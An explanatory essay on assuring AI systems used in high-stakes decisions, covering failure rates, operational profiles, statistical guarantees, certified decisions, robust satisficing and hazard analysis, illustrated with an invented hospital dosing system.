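# Assured AI for high-stakes decisions

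## What it means to assure a decision

Assurance means justifying confidence that a system will not cause a specified harm, or will cause it only very rarely. Engineers developed it for aircraft controls, railway signals and nuclear shutdown systems, where faults need to be found before they cause an accident. They now have to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from a design that someone can read.

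In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so only very rarely. They quantify "very rarely", for example as no more than once in a million demands, where a demand is one occasion when somebody calls on the system to act. Assurance is the process of justifying such a claim well enough that believing it is rational and later experience will very likely confirm it. A system that happens never to fail is not assured in this sense if nobody can justify such a claim about it.

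Others use the word much more loosely. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) defines it to include outcomes that are valid, explainable to a layman, ethical, unbiased and fair. These are all desirable, but a claim that names a failure and gives a number has an advantage for whoever must sign the system off, because it can turn out to be false. Assurance also differs from choosing the option with the best expected result, because expected performance is "a weak guide" in high-stakes settings (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026, *Assured Autonomy*).

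### An invented example

A hypothetical hospital system proposes doses of a blood thinner, a drug that prevents clots but causes bleeding if the dose is too high. The system receives each patient's age, weight, kidney function, latest clotting test, other medicines and recent doses, and it proposes the next daily dose in milligrams. It makes 200,000 proposals a year, and the hospital allows at most one harmful dose per 100,000 proposals.

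A system exactly at that limit would propose an average of two harmful doses a year. If the failures are independent, about one year in seven would have none, and about one in nineteen would have five or more. The first year's count therefore cannot prove whether the system meets its limit, and a count of zero is only weak evidence that it does. On Bloomfield and Rushby's rough scale, a failure rate of one in a thousand calls for weak assurance and one in a million for modest assurance, so the invented system falls between the two.

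### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which ordinary speech uses more or less interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the usual reference. A failure is a departure from correct service that the user can see. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for years before it causes one.

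Suppose that the invented dosing system misreads kidney results from one outside laboratory, which reports them in different units. The misreading routine is the fault. It does nothing until a sample from that laboratory arrives, at which point the system holds a wrong value for the patient's kidney function, and that is the error. Perhaps the patient's other results keep the dose low anyway and nothing comes of it. If they don't, the system proposes a harmful dose and has failed. (In a trained model the fault is usually much harder to point at. It may be a kind of patient that was missing from the training examples, and there is no faulty line of code to find.)

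Assurance claims are about failures, but a lot of engineering effort goes into removing faults, and a team can fix faults for months while barely changing how often the system fails or harms anyone. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reproduces data on large IBM products in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calculates that removing a hundred of these faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

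This is one reason to separate making a system reliable from justifying the belief that it is. Littlewood treats both as engineering tasks and regards the second as the difficult one. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, add that engineers sometimes cannot meet the most demanding requirements, and more often cannot show that a particular product has met them. Following good practice is not enough to show this, because there is little hard evidence of how much it improves the chance of meeting them.

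Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same point to AI. They welcome recent work on making AI systems more reliable but say it does not amount to assurance, which needs a rationally justified claim that failures will stay below some bound. If retraining halves the number of harmful doses the invented system proposes, patients are better off, but the hospital still doesn't know whether the rate fell from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, which is far over the limit, or from one in a million to one in two million. To find out, it needs evidence and an argument, which engineers set out in a document called an assurance case. The hospital may also need a simpler component that can block the model's bad doses, so that less depends on the model.

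### How often a system fails depends on who uses it

A conventional program that fails on some input will fail on that input every time until somebody repairs it. It may seem odd, then, to speak of its probability of failure. Littlewood's answer is that the uncertainty lies in the use: nobody knows when one of the inputs that trigger the fault will next turn up. (Many AI systems also draw their outputs partly at random, which adds a second source of uncertainty.)

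The operational profile describes that use. It records how often each kind of input occurs in real operation. The failure probability per demand, which the standards call the probability of failure on demand, is the chance that the system fails on one case drawn from the profile. In Zhao's simplified setting it is a sum over all possible cases x:

failure probability per demand = Σ P(x) · F(x)

P(x) is the probability that the next case is x. F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. Whatever determines whether the system has failed is called the oracle, which may be a specialist, a rule or a later blood test. Together, P(x) and F(x) give the probability that the system fails on the next case. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes the same kind of quantity as the share of incorrect responses in an endless run of random inputs.

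Some invented figures show how much the profile matters. Say that the dosing system proposes a harmful dose for one in 1,000 patients who have severe kidney disease and also take a certain antibiotic, and for one in a million of everybody else. In a hospital where the first group makes up 0.5% of cases, the sum is

0.005 × 0.001 + 0.995 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000006

or 0.6 harmful doses in 100,000, comfortably inside the limit. A hospital with a large kidney unit might see that group in 2% of cases. Its figure is about 2.1 in 100,000, more than twice the limit, and the software is identical.

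Measured data show the same effect. Zhao reports an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. Changing the assumed mix of the two tasks substantially changed the reliability that the evaluators inferred. The mixes were illustrative, not records of actual use, but a reliability figure is still incomplete without a profile.

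Demands also have to be countable. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) treats a demand as one complete input to the whole workflow, which for the invented dosing system is one patient case for which staff want a dose. Systems that run continuously need a failure rate over time instead. Littlewood gives an example of each kind of requirement. The software protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000, while an aircraft's flight controls might have to stay below one failure in a billion flight hours.

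Some experienced engineers reject all of this for design faults. Littlewood and Strigini describe colleagues they respect who think that such probabilities are infeasible to establish, and that demanding them tempts vendors to delude themselves. These colleagues would prefer better practices without a number. Littlewood and Strigini reply that arguing about which practices are better requires asking which of them make accidents less frequent, and that this is already a question about probability. The reply seems right, but the worry about self-delusion remains, because a number based on poor evidence looks just like one based on good evidence. This is why there is interest in stating how strong a guarantee is.

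### Deterministic, probabilistic and statistical guarantees

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, rank guarantees by strength. A deterministic guarantee states that there are no failures at all. A probabilistic guarantee states that there will be no failure with a certain probability. A statistical guarantee, the weakest, puts a ceiling on the error rate and attaches a confidence to the ceiling:

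P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

"Error" here has its machine-learning meaning, the share of cases that the system gets wrong. The engineers in the previous pages used it to mean a faulty internal state. The assessor chooses two small numbers, epsilon (ε) and delta (δ). In words, we can be more than 1 − δ confident that the system will be wrong in no more than a fraction ε of the cases it meets. For the invented dosing system, ε is 0.00001, or one in 100,000, and a hospital that wants 95% confidence sets δ to 0.05.

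Both ε and δ are small probabilities of something bad, but they measure different things. ε is about how often the system proposes a harmful dose. δ is about the chance that the evidence is misleading, because the testers may have drawn an unusually easy batch of patients that made a bad system look good. On the standard interpretation, if they repeated the whole test many times with fresh batches and calculated a new ceiling each time, the ceiling would be correct in more than 95% of the repetitions. More testing can reduce δ, but it doesn't make the system any safer.

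Littlewood and Strigini hold that nobody is ever certain that a claim of this kind is true, so they pair the claim with the confidence in it. Either is almost meaningless without the other. A hospital might be 99% confident of fewer than one failure in 10,000, or 60% confident of fewer than one in a million, and it is not obvious which it should prefer.

A probabilistic guarantee has no δ because it doesn't depend on a sample that could mislead. For the dosing system, it would mean deriving the one-in-100,000 figure from knowledge of how the model and its patients behave. Bensalem and colleagues say that practical methods for tight probabilistic guarantees are missing, and that deterministic guarantees are infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. That leaves statistical guarantees, which they hope to achieve for a model with a monitor running alongside it, though they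 left part of the derivation to future work.

Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, makes much the same point about software engineering. She describes the output of generative AI as "probably approximately correct", a phrase from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, and concludes that assurances about such output can only be probabilistic. In the formula, ε corresponds to "approximately" and 1 − δ to "probably".

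Despite the pessimism about deterministic guarantees, some properties of systems that contain AI can be guaranteed this way. For example, a programmer could add a few lines of code after the invented dosing model to reduce any proposed dose above 15 milligrams to 15, and then prove that the final dose never exceeds 15 milligrams, whatever the input. But this wouldn't establish whether 10 milligrams was safe for this particular patient, which is what the hospital wanted to know. A weaker guarantee can be more useful than a deterministic one if it addresses the question that matters.

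### Guaranteed relative to what

A vendor's guarantee of the right answer is incomplete unless it states the specification (a statement, precise enough to check, of what the system must or must not do), the operational domain (the conditions under which the system may work), and the assumptions on which the guarantee depends. Even the most ambitious proposals include such conditions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) asks for a proof that a system will adhere to a safety specification for all inputs, but relative to a model of how the world behaves. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, as providing a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions".

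Shaw retells an old case from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in which the problem lay in the specification. A computer controlled a chemical reactor by adding catalyst, and the rule for emergencies was to keep all "controlled variables" unchanged. The program had just opened the catalyst valve when an emergency arose. The system engineers had used "controlled variables" to mean the temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought it meant the settings in the software, including the valve's, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. A proof could have shown that the program met the requirement as the programmers understood it. Avižienis and colleagues' definition of failure includes such cases, where a service complies with its specification but the specification does not adequately describe the system's function.

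The domain determines which cases may arise. If the hospital makes its claim for adults on its own wards, the claim does not cover a dose for a six-year-old, however good the evidence for adults. The operational profile determines how often those cases arise, so a claim about failure rates needs both a domain and an operational profile.

Assumptions are the easiest part to overlook. Most proved properties have the form "if Y is true, then X is true", as the programmer Hillel Wayne explains in the newsletter Computer Things. His example is binary search, a method that finds an item by repeatedly halving a list. It works correctly on a sorted list, but a proof of that doesn't help someone who gives it an unsorted one. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that checking by logic that a set of assumptions is consistent does not establish that they hold in the deployed system.

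*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a case from April 2026 that shows what a proof can leave uncovered. A version of the compression library zlib had a correctness proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and was then tested with machine-generated inputs. In 105 million runs, by the count quoted on jmason.ie (2026), the application code had no memory errors, a remarkable result for the proof. The testing still found two bugs. One let an attacker stall the program, which no specification ruled out. The other was a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the proof assumed was correct.

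Relying on a machine-checked proof also means assuming that the checker is correct. In August, a post on the computer-security site Openwall (2026) described a forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, that Lean's core checking program had accepted. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September by the security firm Trail of Bits (2026), describes a bug that let a bogus short proof of that theorem pass in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. By then, a pre-release of the next version already contained the patch. Such bugs are a poor reason to distrust proofs in general, since people can fix the checker and use it to recheck old proofs.

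For the invented dosing system, the assumptions that deserve more worry are mundane: that the laboratory reports in the expected units, that the list of medicines is complete, and that the weight on the chart is that of the patient being treated. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, identifying and stating such properties of the environment is often the most difficult and fault-prone part of engineering a system.

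## Why the best decision on average may not be the assured one

Suppose the invented hospital is choosing between two dosing models and wants the one whose proposals its pharmacists have to correct less often. Most corrections are minor, so they are far more common than harmful doses. In trials, pharmacists corrected an estimated 1.0% of model A's proposals and 1.3% of model B's. The optimal decision is the option with the best expected result on the available estimates, which here is model A.

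However, the hospital has much less evidence about A. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate from the true value, is 0.6 percentage points for A and 0.1 for B. That corresponds to roughly 275 test cases for A and 12,800 for B. So A's 1.0% comes from about three corrections, and one more would have put A behind B.

A is still the better bet. If the hospital had no earlier reason to favour either model, there is about a 69% chance that A's true correction rate is lower than B's. But if the hospital has to tell a regulator what rate its model will stay below, it can give a much lower figure with B.

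### Pairing a decision with a bound on its loss

Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, which they revised in October 2026, give a general theory of such choices. An analyst studies some data and hands over a recommended action together with a number R, a ceiling on how much the action will cost. The pair is a certified decision if

P(loss from the recommended action ≤ R) ≥ 1 − α

whatever the true state of the world, among those that the analyst's statistical model allows. R is a certificate, and α does the same job as δ in the statistical guarantees described earlier. A low R therefore means that either the action really does have a low loss, or something has happened that had a probability of at most α.

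To produce such pairs, the analyst first builds a confidence set, a range of possible truths that will contain the actual truth in at least 1 − α of repeated studies. The analyst then finds each action's largest loss in that set and recommends the action whose largest loss is smallest, and R is that loss. The actual loss is at most R with probability at least 1 − α, because the set contains the truth with at least that probability, and whenever it does, the actual loss can't exceed the largest loss in the set.

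Andrews and Chen also prove a completeness theorem, which shows that no other recipe is needed. For any certified decision, however someone reached it, there is a set of possible truths under which the loss from the recommended action would not exceed its ceiling. This is a valid confidence set because the ceiling holds with probability at least 1 − α. Applying the recipe to this set gives a ceiling at least as low as the original, to within an arbitrarily small amount.

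The theorem doesn't specify which confidence set to use, and there are usually many valid ones, none of them best for all data. It does give a reason to choose the option with the lowest ceiling, rather than choosing the one with the best estimate and then working out its error margin. Choosing by ceiling never gives a worse guarantee, and sometimes gives a better one when the margins differ between options.

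### The two models compared

The hospital needs ceilings that hold for both models at once, because it will choose after seeing the results, and the model that looks better may just have been luckier. If the two trials are independent, 95% confidence in both ceilings together means adding 1.95 standard errors to each estimate:

| | Estimated correction rate | Standard error | 95% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
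| Model A | 1.0% | 0.6 | 2.2% |
| Model B | 1.3% | 0.1 | 1.5% |

A has the better estimate and B the better guarantee. Over 200,000 proposals a year, choosing B means about 600 more corrections on the estimates, and a ceiling that is lower by about 1,350. (This calculation is generous to A, because the usual bell-curve approximation is poor with three corrections. An exact method would put A's ceiling at about 3%.)

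Using a different valid confidence set can lead to a different choice. If the hospital added the same margin to both estimates, that margin would have to be about 1.0 percentage point to allow for the noise in A's trial. A would then have the lower ceiling, 2.0% against 2.3%. Both ceilings are correct guarantees, but they are worse than the 1.5% the hospital could have had.

The answer also depends on what the hospital counts as a loss. Suppose it cares about regret, meaning how much worse its chosen model is than the other one. The estimated difference is 0.3 points in A's favour, with a 95% margin of about 1.2 either way. If the hospital picks A, it can be confident of losing no more than 0.9 points, compared with 1.5 if it picks B. So A has the better guarantee on regret, although B has the better guarantee on the correction rate itself. The correction rate is more relevant for assurance,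 because regret can be low even when both models are bad, and that doesn't help patients.

### How often the two answers differ

Andrews and Chen apply their theory to routing, the choice of which language model should answer a user's query. They take quality scores as of August 24, 2026 from Arena, a leaderboard built from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their comparisons. When Andrews and Chen considered quality alone, every method selected the model with the highest estimate, which was Claude Fable among all 394 models and Kimi K3 among the 218 non-proprietary ones.

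They then took price into account, estimating from usage data that customers would pay about $9.24 more per million tokens (the fragments of text providers charge for) for 100 extra points of quality. Among non-proprietary models, GLM 5.3 then had the highest estimated value, but with a much larger standard error than the runner-up, Mimo 2.5. The methods that let them choose by guarantee led them to Mimo 2.5, with a tighter guarantee than any of the other methods could give for GLM 5.3.

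This was the only disagreement in eight comparisons. It disappeared when the weight on price was halved or doubled, and also when regret was certified, with GLM 5.3 again ahead. The best estimate and the best guarantee seem to conflict only when two options are close and the evidence for them is very unequal. That may be unusual on a leaderboard, but it is common when a hospital compares an established product with a new one.

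Their other application shows how much a certificate can depend on an assumption about behaviour. An experiment in Seattle helped low-income families move to neighbourhoods where children tend to earn more as adults. If families spread evenly over the recommended neighbourhoods, the children's average gain in adult income rank is certified to be at least 4.0 percentiles. If they cluster about as much as the real families did, and in the worst of those neighbourhoods, the certified gain falls slightly below zero, even though the data and the recommended neighbourhoods are the same.

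### Deciding whether to accept a recommendation

The person who must approve a system often can't redo the analysis. Andrews and Chen consider someone who sees only the recommendation and its ceiling R, and who can fall back on a safe default with a known loss C. The simple rule is to accept the recommendation only if R ≤ C.

Suppose the invented hospital's default is a printed dosing chart, and pharmacists correct 1.6% of the doses doctors calculate from it. The hospital should accept B, whose ceiling of 1.5% is below that rate, and reject A, whose ceiling of 2.2% is above it, even though A's estimate is well below 1.6%.

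This rule protects the hospital less than it appears to. Put losses on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that pharmacists have to correct every dose. If the certificate is right, the loss is at most C. With probability up to α it is wrong, and then the loss could be anything up to 1. So

expected loss ≤ (1 − α) · C + α · 1 = C + α(1 − C)

With C = 1.6% and α = 5%, the limit is 0.016 + 0.05 × 0.984, or about 6.5%. That is four times the default, and almost all of the excess comes from the 5% chance that the certificate is wrong. If the trial was misleading, the hospital installs a bad model for every patient, so patients don't face this risk independently.

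The usual 95% confidence is therefore too low when a wrong certificate could be very harmful. To keep the possible excess over the default to 0.1 percentage points, the hospital would need an α of about 0.001, or 99.9% confidence. The ceilings would then lie 3.3 standard errors above the estimates. B's would rise to 1.63%, just over the default, so the hospital would have to keep using its chart until it had tested B on about 2,600 more patients, assuming the estimate stayed the same.

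The problem is far worse for harmful doses. If the hospital accepted a system at its limit of one in 100,000 with 95% confidence, the same formula would guarantee only that the expected rate of harmful doses is at most about 5%, or 5,000 times the limit. For the possible excess to be as small as the limit, α would also have to be about one in 100,000. In general, higher stakes require a smaller α.

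The formula is pessimistic because it assumes the maximum loss whenever the certificate is wrong. Another remedy is therefore to cap that loss by some means that doesn't depend on the certificate. If the hospital could be sure that corrections would never exceed 10%, the 1 in the formula would become 0.1, and the limit on expected loss would drop from 6.5% to 2.0% with no change in α.

The formula gives no protection against losses that have no natural maximum. For these, Andrews and Chen describe a different certificate, which requires the ratio of the actual loss to R to average no more than 1. Anyone who accepts only when R ≤ C then has an expected loss of at most 2C, however bad the worst outcome might be.

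The paper also considers people who aren't purely cautious. Someone who believes that systems usually do better than their ceilings may want to accept A at 2.2%. If that person weighs both this belief and the worst case, the best policy is either never to accept, or always to accept when R is at most C and to accept with decreasing probability as R rises above C. The more weight the worst case gets, the less likely acceptance above C becomes.

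### Choosing what is good enough under the widest range of conditions

All of this requires a statistical model of the evidence, and for some choices there isn't a credible one. *What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) recommends robust satisficing in such cases. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. A robust satisficer decides what outcome would be good enough, then chooses the option that achieves it under the widest range of possible futures.

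One of their examples is a student who wants to study field biology and has to choose between Brown and Swarthmore. If Brown has three suitable biologists and Swarthmore has one, Brown is the more robust choice, because it would still be satisfactory if a professor left. Another is a saver who needs $1 million at retirement. The investment plan that reaches $1 million under the widest range of conditions may be very different from the plan with the highest expected return.

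This differs from minimax, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Sometimes nobody can say what the worst case is, and even when it is known, a robust satisficer wants an acceptable result across many futures, of which the worst is only one. Schwartz and colleagues also maintain that the method needs no probabilities. A choice's robustness is how much things can change before it stops being acceptable, so the student can compare the colleges' robustness without estimating how likely any professor is to leave.

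The dosing models cast doubt on this last claim. Suppose a correction rate of 1.6% or less is good enough. The estimate for A could be wrong by 0.6 percentage points before A missed that target, and the estimate for B by only 0.3, so A seems more robust when error is measured in percentage points. But 0.6 points is one standard error for A, and 0.3 points is three standard errors for B, so B is far more robust when error is measured in standard errors. The second comparison is clearly the sensible one, but standard errors come from a probability model of the trials, and robust satisficing was supposed to work without such a model.

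The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise a general version of this doubt in *Tough enough?*, which concerns long-term policy. Analysts at the research organisation RAND have recommended robust satisficing for such policy because nobody can put trustworthy probabilities on the distant future. But saying that a policy does well in more of the plausible futures than its rival requires a way to measure "more", and such a measure looks very like a probability. The same problem arises if the analyst counts probability estimates instead of futures. Someone who thinks the chance of a flood is equally likely to be 10% or 30% is already committed to a single probability of 20%.

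They suggest a possible solution, which is that no estimate in the set is the correct one, because the evidence is vague and supports only the set as a whole. In that case, a measure of the set's size would not be a probability that any member is correct. They are unsure how persuasive this is, and it doesn't help an analyst who counts possible futures, since exactly one of those will happen.

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why robustness should go with satisficing, when one could instead look for the option that is best under the widest range of assumptions. Their answer borrows from voting theory. If each plausible probability estimate has a vote, and 60% favour a climate policy combining a tax with a subsidy while 40% favour a tax alone, the combined policy wins. But if there are two versions of the combined policy, one with a larger subsidy, and each estimate votes only for its favourite,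 the 60% may divide equally between them, and the tax alone then wins with 40%. If each estimate can approve every policy that is good enough, most of those that approve one version will also approve the other, so having two versions does not make the combined policy lose.

This defence works only if "good enough" is a fixed standard. RAND's analysts usually define it by regret, and under that definition adding an option to the list can change which of the others are acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad add that an outcome can be a disaster even if nothing better was available. A harmful dose is likewise harmful even if no available model is safer, which is a good reason for the invented hospital to set its limit at one in 100,000 instead of asking for the best model on the market. Mogensen and Thorstad don't regard the matter as settled, however, because some other voting rule with no threshold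 might be better still.

They also complain that rules that look only at the worst case give great weight to the most pessimistic estimate and ignore the moderate ones. This complaint applies to certified decisions too. The hospital that chooses B for its ceiling accepts 600 extra expected corrections a year to guard against possibilities that are mostly unlikely. That is reasonable if a high correction rate would be dangerous, but wasteful if it would merely be a nuisance.

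### When the best decision is also the assured one

If the hospital had tested A as thoroughly as B, A's ceiling would have been 1.2% and B's 1.5%, so A would have been the better choice on both its estimate and its ceiling. More evidence tends to remove the conflict between the two measures because it brings the ceilings closer to the estimates.

For some problems, a computer can prove a limit on how far a decision is from the best one. Suppose a hospital wants the cheapest weekly rota for the nurses who take blood samples. An optimisation program finds a rota that costs $102,000 and proves that no rota can cost less than $100,000. The difference, about 2%, is called the optimality gap. The hospital knows that finding the best rota would save at most $2,000, even without knowing what that rota is.

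The solver gets the lower figure by relaxing the problem, for example by allowing half a nurse to work a shift. The looser rules still allow every real rota, so the cheapest relaxed rota can't cost more than the cheapest real one. The solver then splits the problem into cases, such as rotas where a particular nurse works on Monday and rotas where she doesn't, and relaxes each case separately. It discards any case whose lower figure is above the cost of the best rota found so far. The gap narrows as the solver continues, and if it reaches zero, the best rota found is provably the cheapest. In Andrews and Chen's terms, the gap is a ceiling on regret with α = 0.

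This proof depends on its assumptions, such as the forecast number of blood samples. No solver can calculate a gap for a dosing model's correction rate, because that rate depends on patients and pharmacists rather than on a known formula.

### The cost of withholding a better system

A serious objection to insisting on guarantees is that, if a system is better on average than current practice, patients suffer while everyone waits for the proof.

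A study that Microsoft published in Science in October 2026 strengthens the objection. Its system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of clinical experts that decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as the results arrive (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*). An earlier version of the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the evaluation, which turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated encounters where a doctor or an AI system has to request each piece of information and decide when to commit to a diagnosis.

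The system was right in 83% of these cases. General physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and internet searches and in 22% without them, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. If the 83% and 36% figures carried over to real patients, a hospital would miss 47 more diagnoses for every hundred very hard cases it kept from the system.

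But requiring a guarantee would not block a system with such a large advantage. The system was wrong in 17% of the 304 hard cases, with a 95% upper confidence bound of about 21%. The default, a general physician with reference materials, was wrong in 64%. The system easily passes the adoption rule, even with a much smaller α. The rule holds back systems like model A, whose advantage is small compared with the uncertainty about it.

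The study may not have measured the right losses. It compared the system with general physicians, but 박 reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard. The relevant C is then the specialists' error rate, which may be much lower than 64%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients.

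Wrong diagnoses also differ in how much harm they do. One in five of the system's errors might lead to a harmful treatment, but only one in twenty of the physicians' errors, because unsure physicians tend to order another test. In a hundred cases, the system would then cause 3.4 harmful treatments and the physicians 3.2, even though the system is far more accurate. These rates of harm are hypothetical, but they are consistent with the study's accuracy figures. Microsoft has arranged a clinical study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could provide some of the missing evidence.

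The objection succeeds against one kind of rule, a fixed limit that people apply to the new system but not to the old practice. Suppose that doctors at the invented hospital, without the system, propose a harmful dose once in 10,000 cases, and that the hospital can show with very high confidence that the system does so at most once in 50,000. The system misses the limit of one in 100,000, but the doctors miss it by more. Rejecting the system for missing the limit would mean about 20 harmful doses a year instead of at most about four. The hospital should therefore use the system and keep working towards the limit.

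## Deciding which errors matter, how rare they must be and what counts as right

The invented hospital allows at most one harmful dose per 100,000 proposals, but nobody can test whether a system meets that limit yet, because the hospital hasn't decided whether too low a dose counts as harmful or who judges each case. It also hasn't explained why it chose one in 100,000 rather than one in a million.

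Mistakes at this stage can matter more than mistakes in the software. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from engineers failing to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to an earlier step, in which engineers check that the requirements address every hazard. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after its designers failed to address the danger of a single faulty sensor.

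### Finding the ways a decision can cause harm

A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, and hazard analysis is the search for them. In one established method, HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team goes through a system's outputs and considers what would happen if each were late, wrong or absent. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest also considering whether the output might be biased, offensive or a lie.

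Some accidents happen even when every component works as intended. Suppose the dosing system proposes the right dose and a nurse gives it, but a doctor who hasn't seen the record orders the same dose by hand. The patient receives twice the right amount, and no test of the model would have revealed the danger. Analysts will find such cases only if they treat the users and their institution as part of the system.

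System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed with a colleague, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of the controllers (people, organisations or machines), showing what each can do and what feedback it receives. For each action, they look for situations in which it would be unsafe, then work out what could cause those situations.

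*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four ways in which an action can be unsafe. Applied to the invented system's one action, proposing a dose, they give:

| How the action is unsafe | Invented example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen | The system is down over a weekend, and a patient misses a dose and develops a clot |
| It happens and causes harm | The system misreads a kidney result and proposes too much |
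| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The system calculates the dose before the morning's clotting test arrives |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The system keeps proposing the high starting dose for a week |

The hospital considered only the second row when it set its limit. The limit counts harmful proposals, and a missed dose involves no proposal, so a system could miss hundreds of doses and still meet the limit.

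In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to a real research project, an artificial pancreas that gives insulin to people with diabetes. The software learns each patient's doses by reinforcement learning, trial and error with a score for good results. They listed four losses: life or health, quality of life, efficiency and money. They identified two hazards, giving more insulin than the patient needs at a given time, and giving less.

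In their diagram, the software sets the amount and timing of each dose, a pump delivers it, a sensor reports the patient's glucose level to the software, and the patient controls nothing. The analysts used this diagram to derive 17 unsafe actions, such as the software delaying a dose or the sensor sending a wrong reading. They found seven possible causes, including a badly designed score, a damaged tube and a sensor that takes readings more or less often than the software is designed for.

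All of these were technical faults. When Rismani and colleagues widened the boundary to include physicians and family caregivers, they found dangers that closer study of the pump and software would not have revealed. A physician might prescribe the device to an unsuitable patient, or a caregiver might misread an alert and fail to step in.

The results also depend on who does the analysis. Rismani and colleagues recommend having several people with different backgrounds do it and comparing their lists. The device was still at the research stage, so there was no accident record to show what the analysts had missed.

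If every entry on a hazard list is a software fault, the boundary is probably too narrow. A list that stays the same while the design changes is also a bad sign, because remedies bring their own hazards. For example, a fire suppression system can fail, and staff learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often.

### How rare is rare enough

Engineers generally measure risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. If the severity is fixed, they can limit the risk by limiting the frequency, so most assurance claims are about rates. When there are several kinds of harm, engineers need a common scale of severity, and choosing one is a value judgement. No formula can establish, for example, whether 1,000 cases of heavy bruising are worse than one bleed in the brain.

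Regulators of civil aircraft avoid much of this difficulty by setting a separate limit for each level of severity. A failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people should happen less than about once in ten million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). For a failure that would prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely, the limit is about once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the stricter limit comes from requiring that no such failure be expected in the whole working life of all aircraft of one type. A modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each, which leads to a limit of roughly one failure per billion hours.

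These limits are per hour, whereas the invented hospital's limit is per demand. Multiplying the failure probability per demand by the number of demands per hour converts one to the other. The hospital's 200,000 proposals a year are about 23 an hour, so its limit allows one harmful dose about every 4,400 hours. To have only one in a billion hours, it would need a system that proposed a harmful dose once in 23 billion cases. A much higher failure probability per demand can be adequate for a system that rarely has to act. For example, a nuclear shutdown system that has to act once a year and fails on one demand in 1,000 will fail about once in 1,000 years.

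For a busy system, even a small probability adds up. If each of n proposals independently has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful proposal is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.00001 and n = 200,000, which give the hospital's average of two harmful doses a year, that chance is 86%. To have a 95% chance of a year with no harmful doses, the hospital would need a limit of about one in 3.9 million. If fifty hospitals of the same size used the system at the original limit, they could expect 100 harmful doses a year in total, although each patient's risk would be the same. A national regulator may therefore want a stricter limit than any one hospital would set.

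The 86% figure assumes that failures are independent. Suppose instead that about once in ten years a laboratory changes its units without warning, and the system harms 20 patients in one morning. The average is still two patients a year, but the chance of any harm in a given year is about 10%. If the hospital would find 20 simultaneous injuries harder to treat than 20 separate ones, it needs a limit on the number of patients harmed in one incident as well as on the average rate of harm.

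#### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law often requires whoever creates a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), even if it is already under a set limit. They must reduce the risk further unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Suppose the invented hospital already meets its limit, but an extra check costing $20,000 a year would prevent one of the two expected harmful doses. Under ALARP, the hospital should almost certainly add the check.

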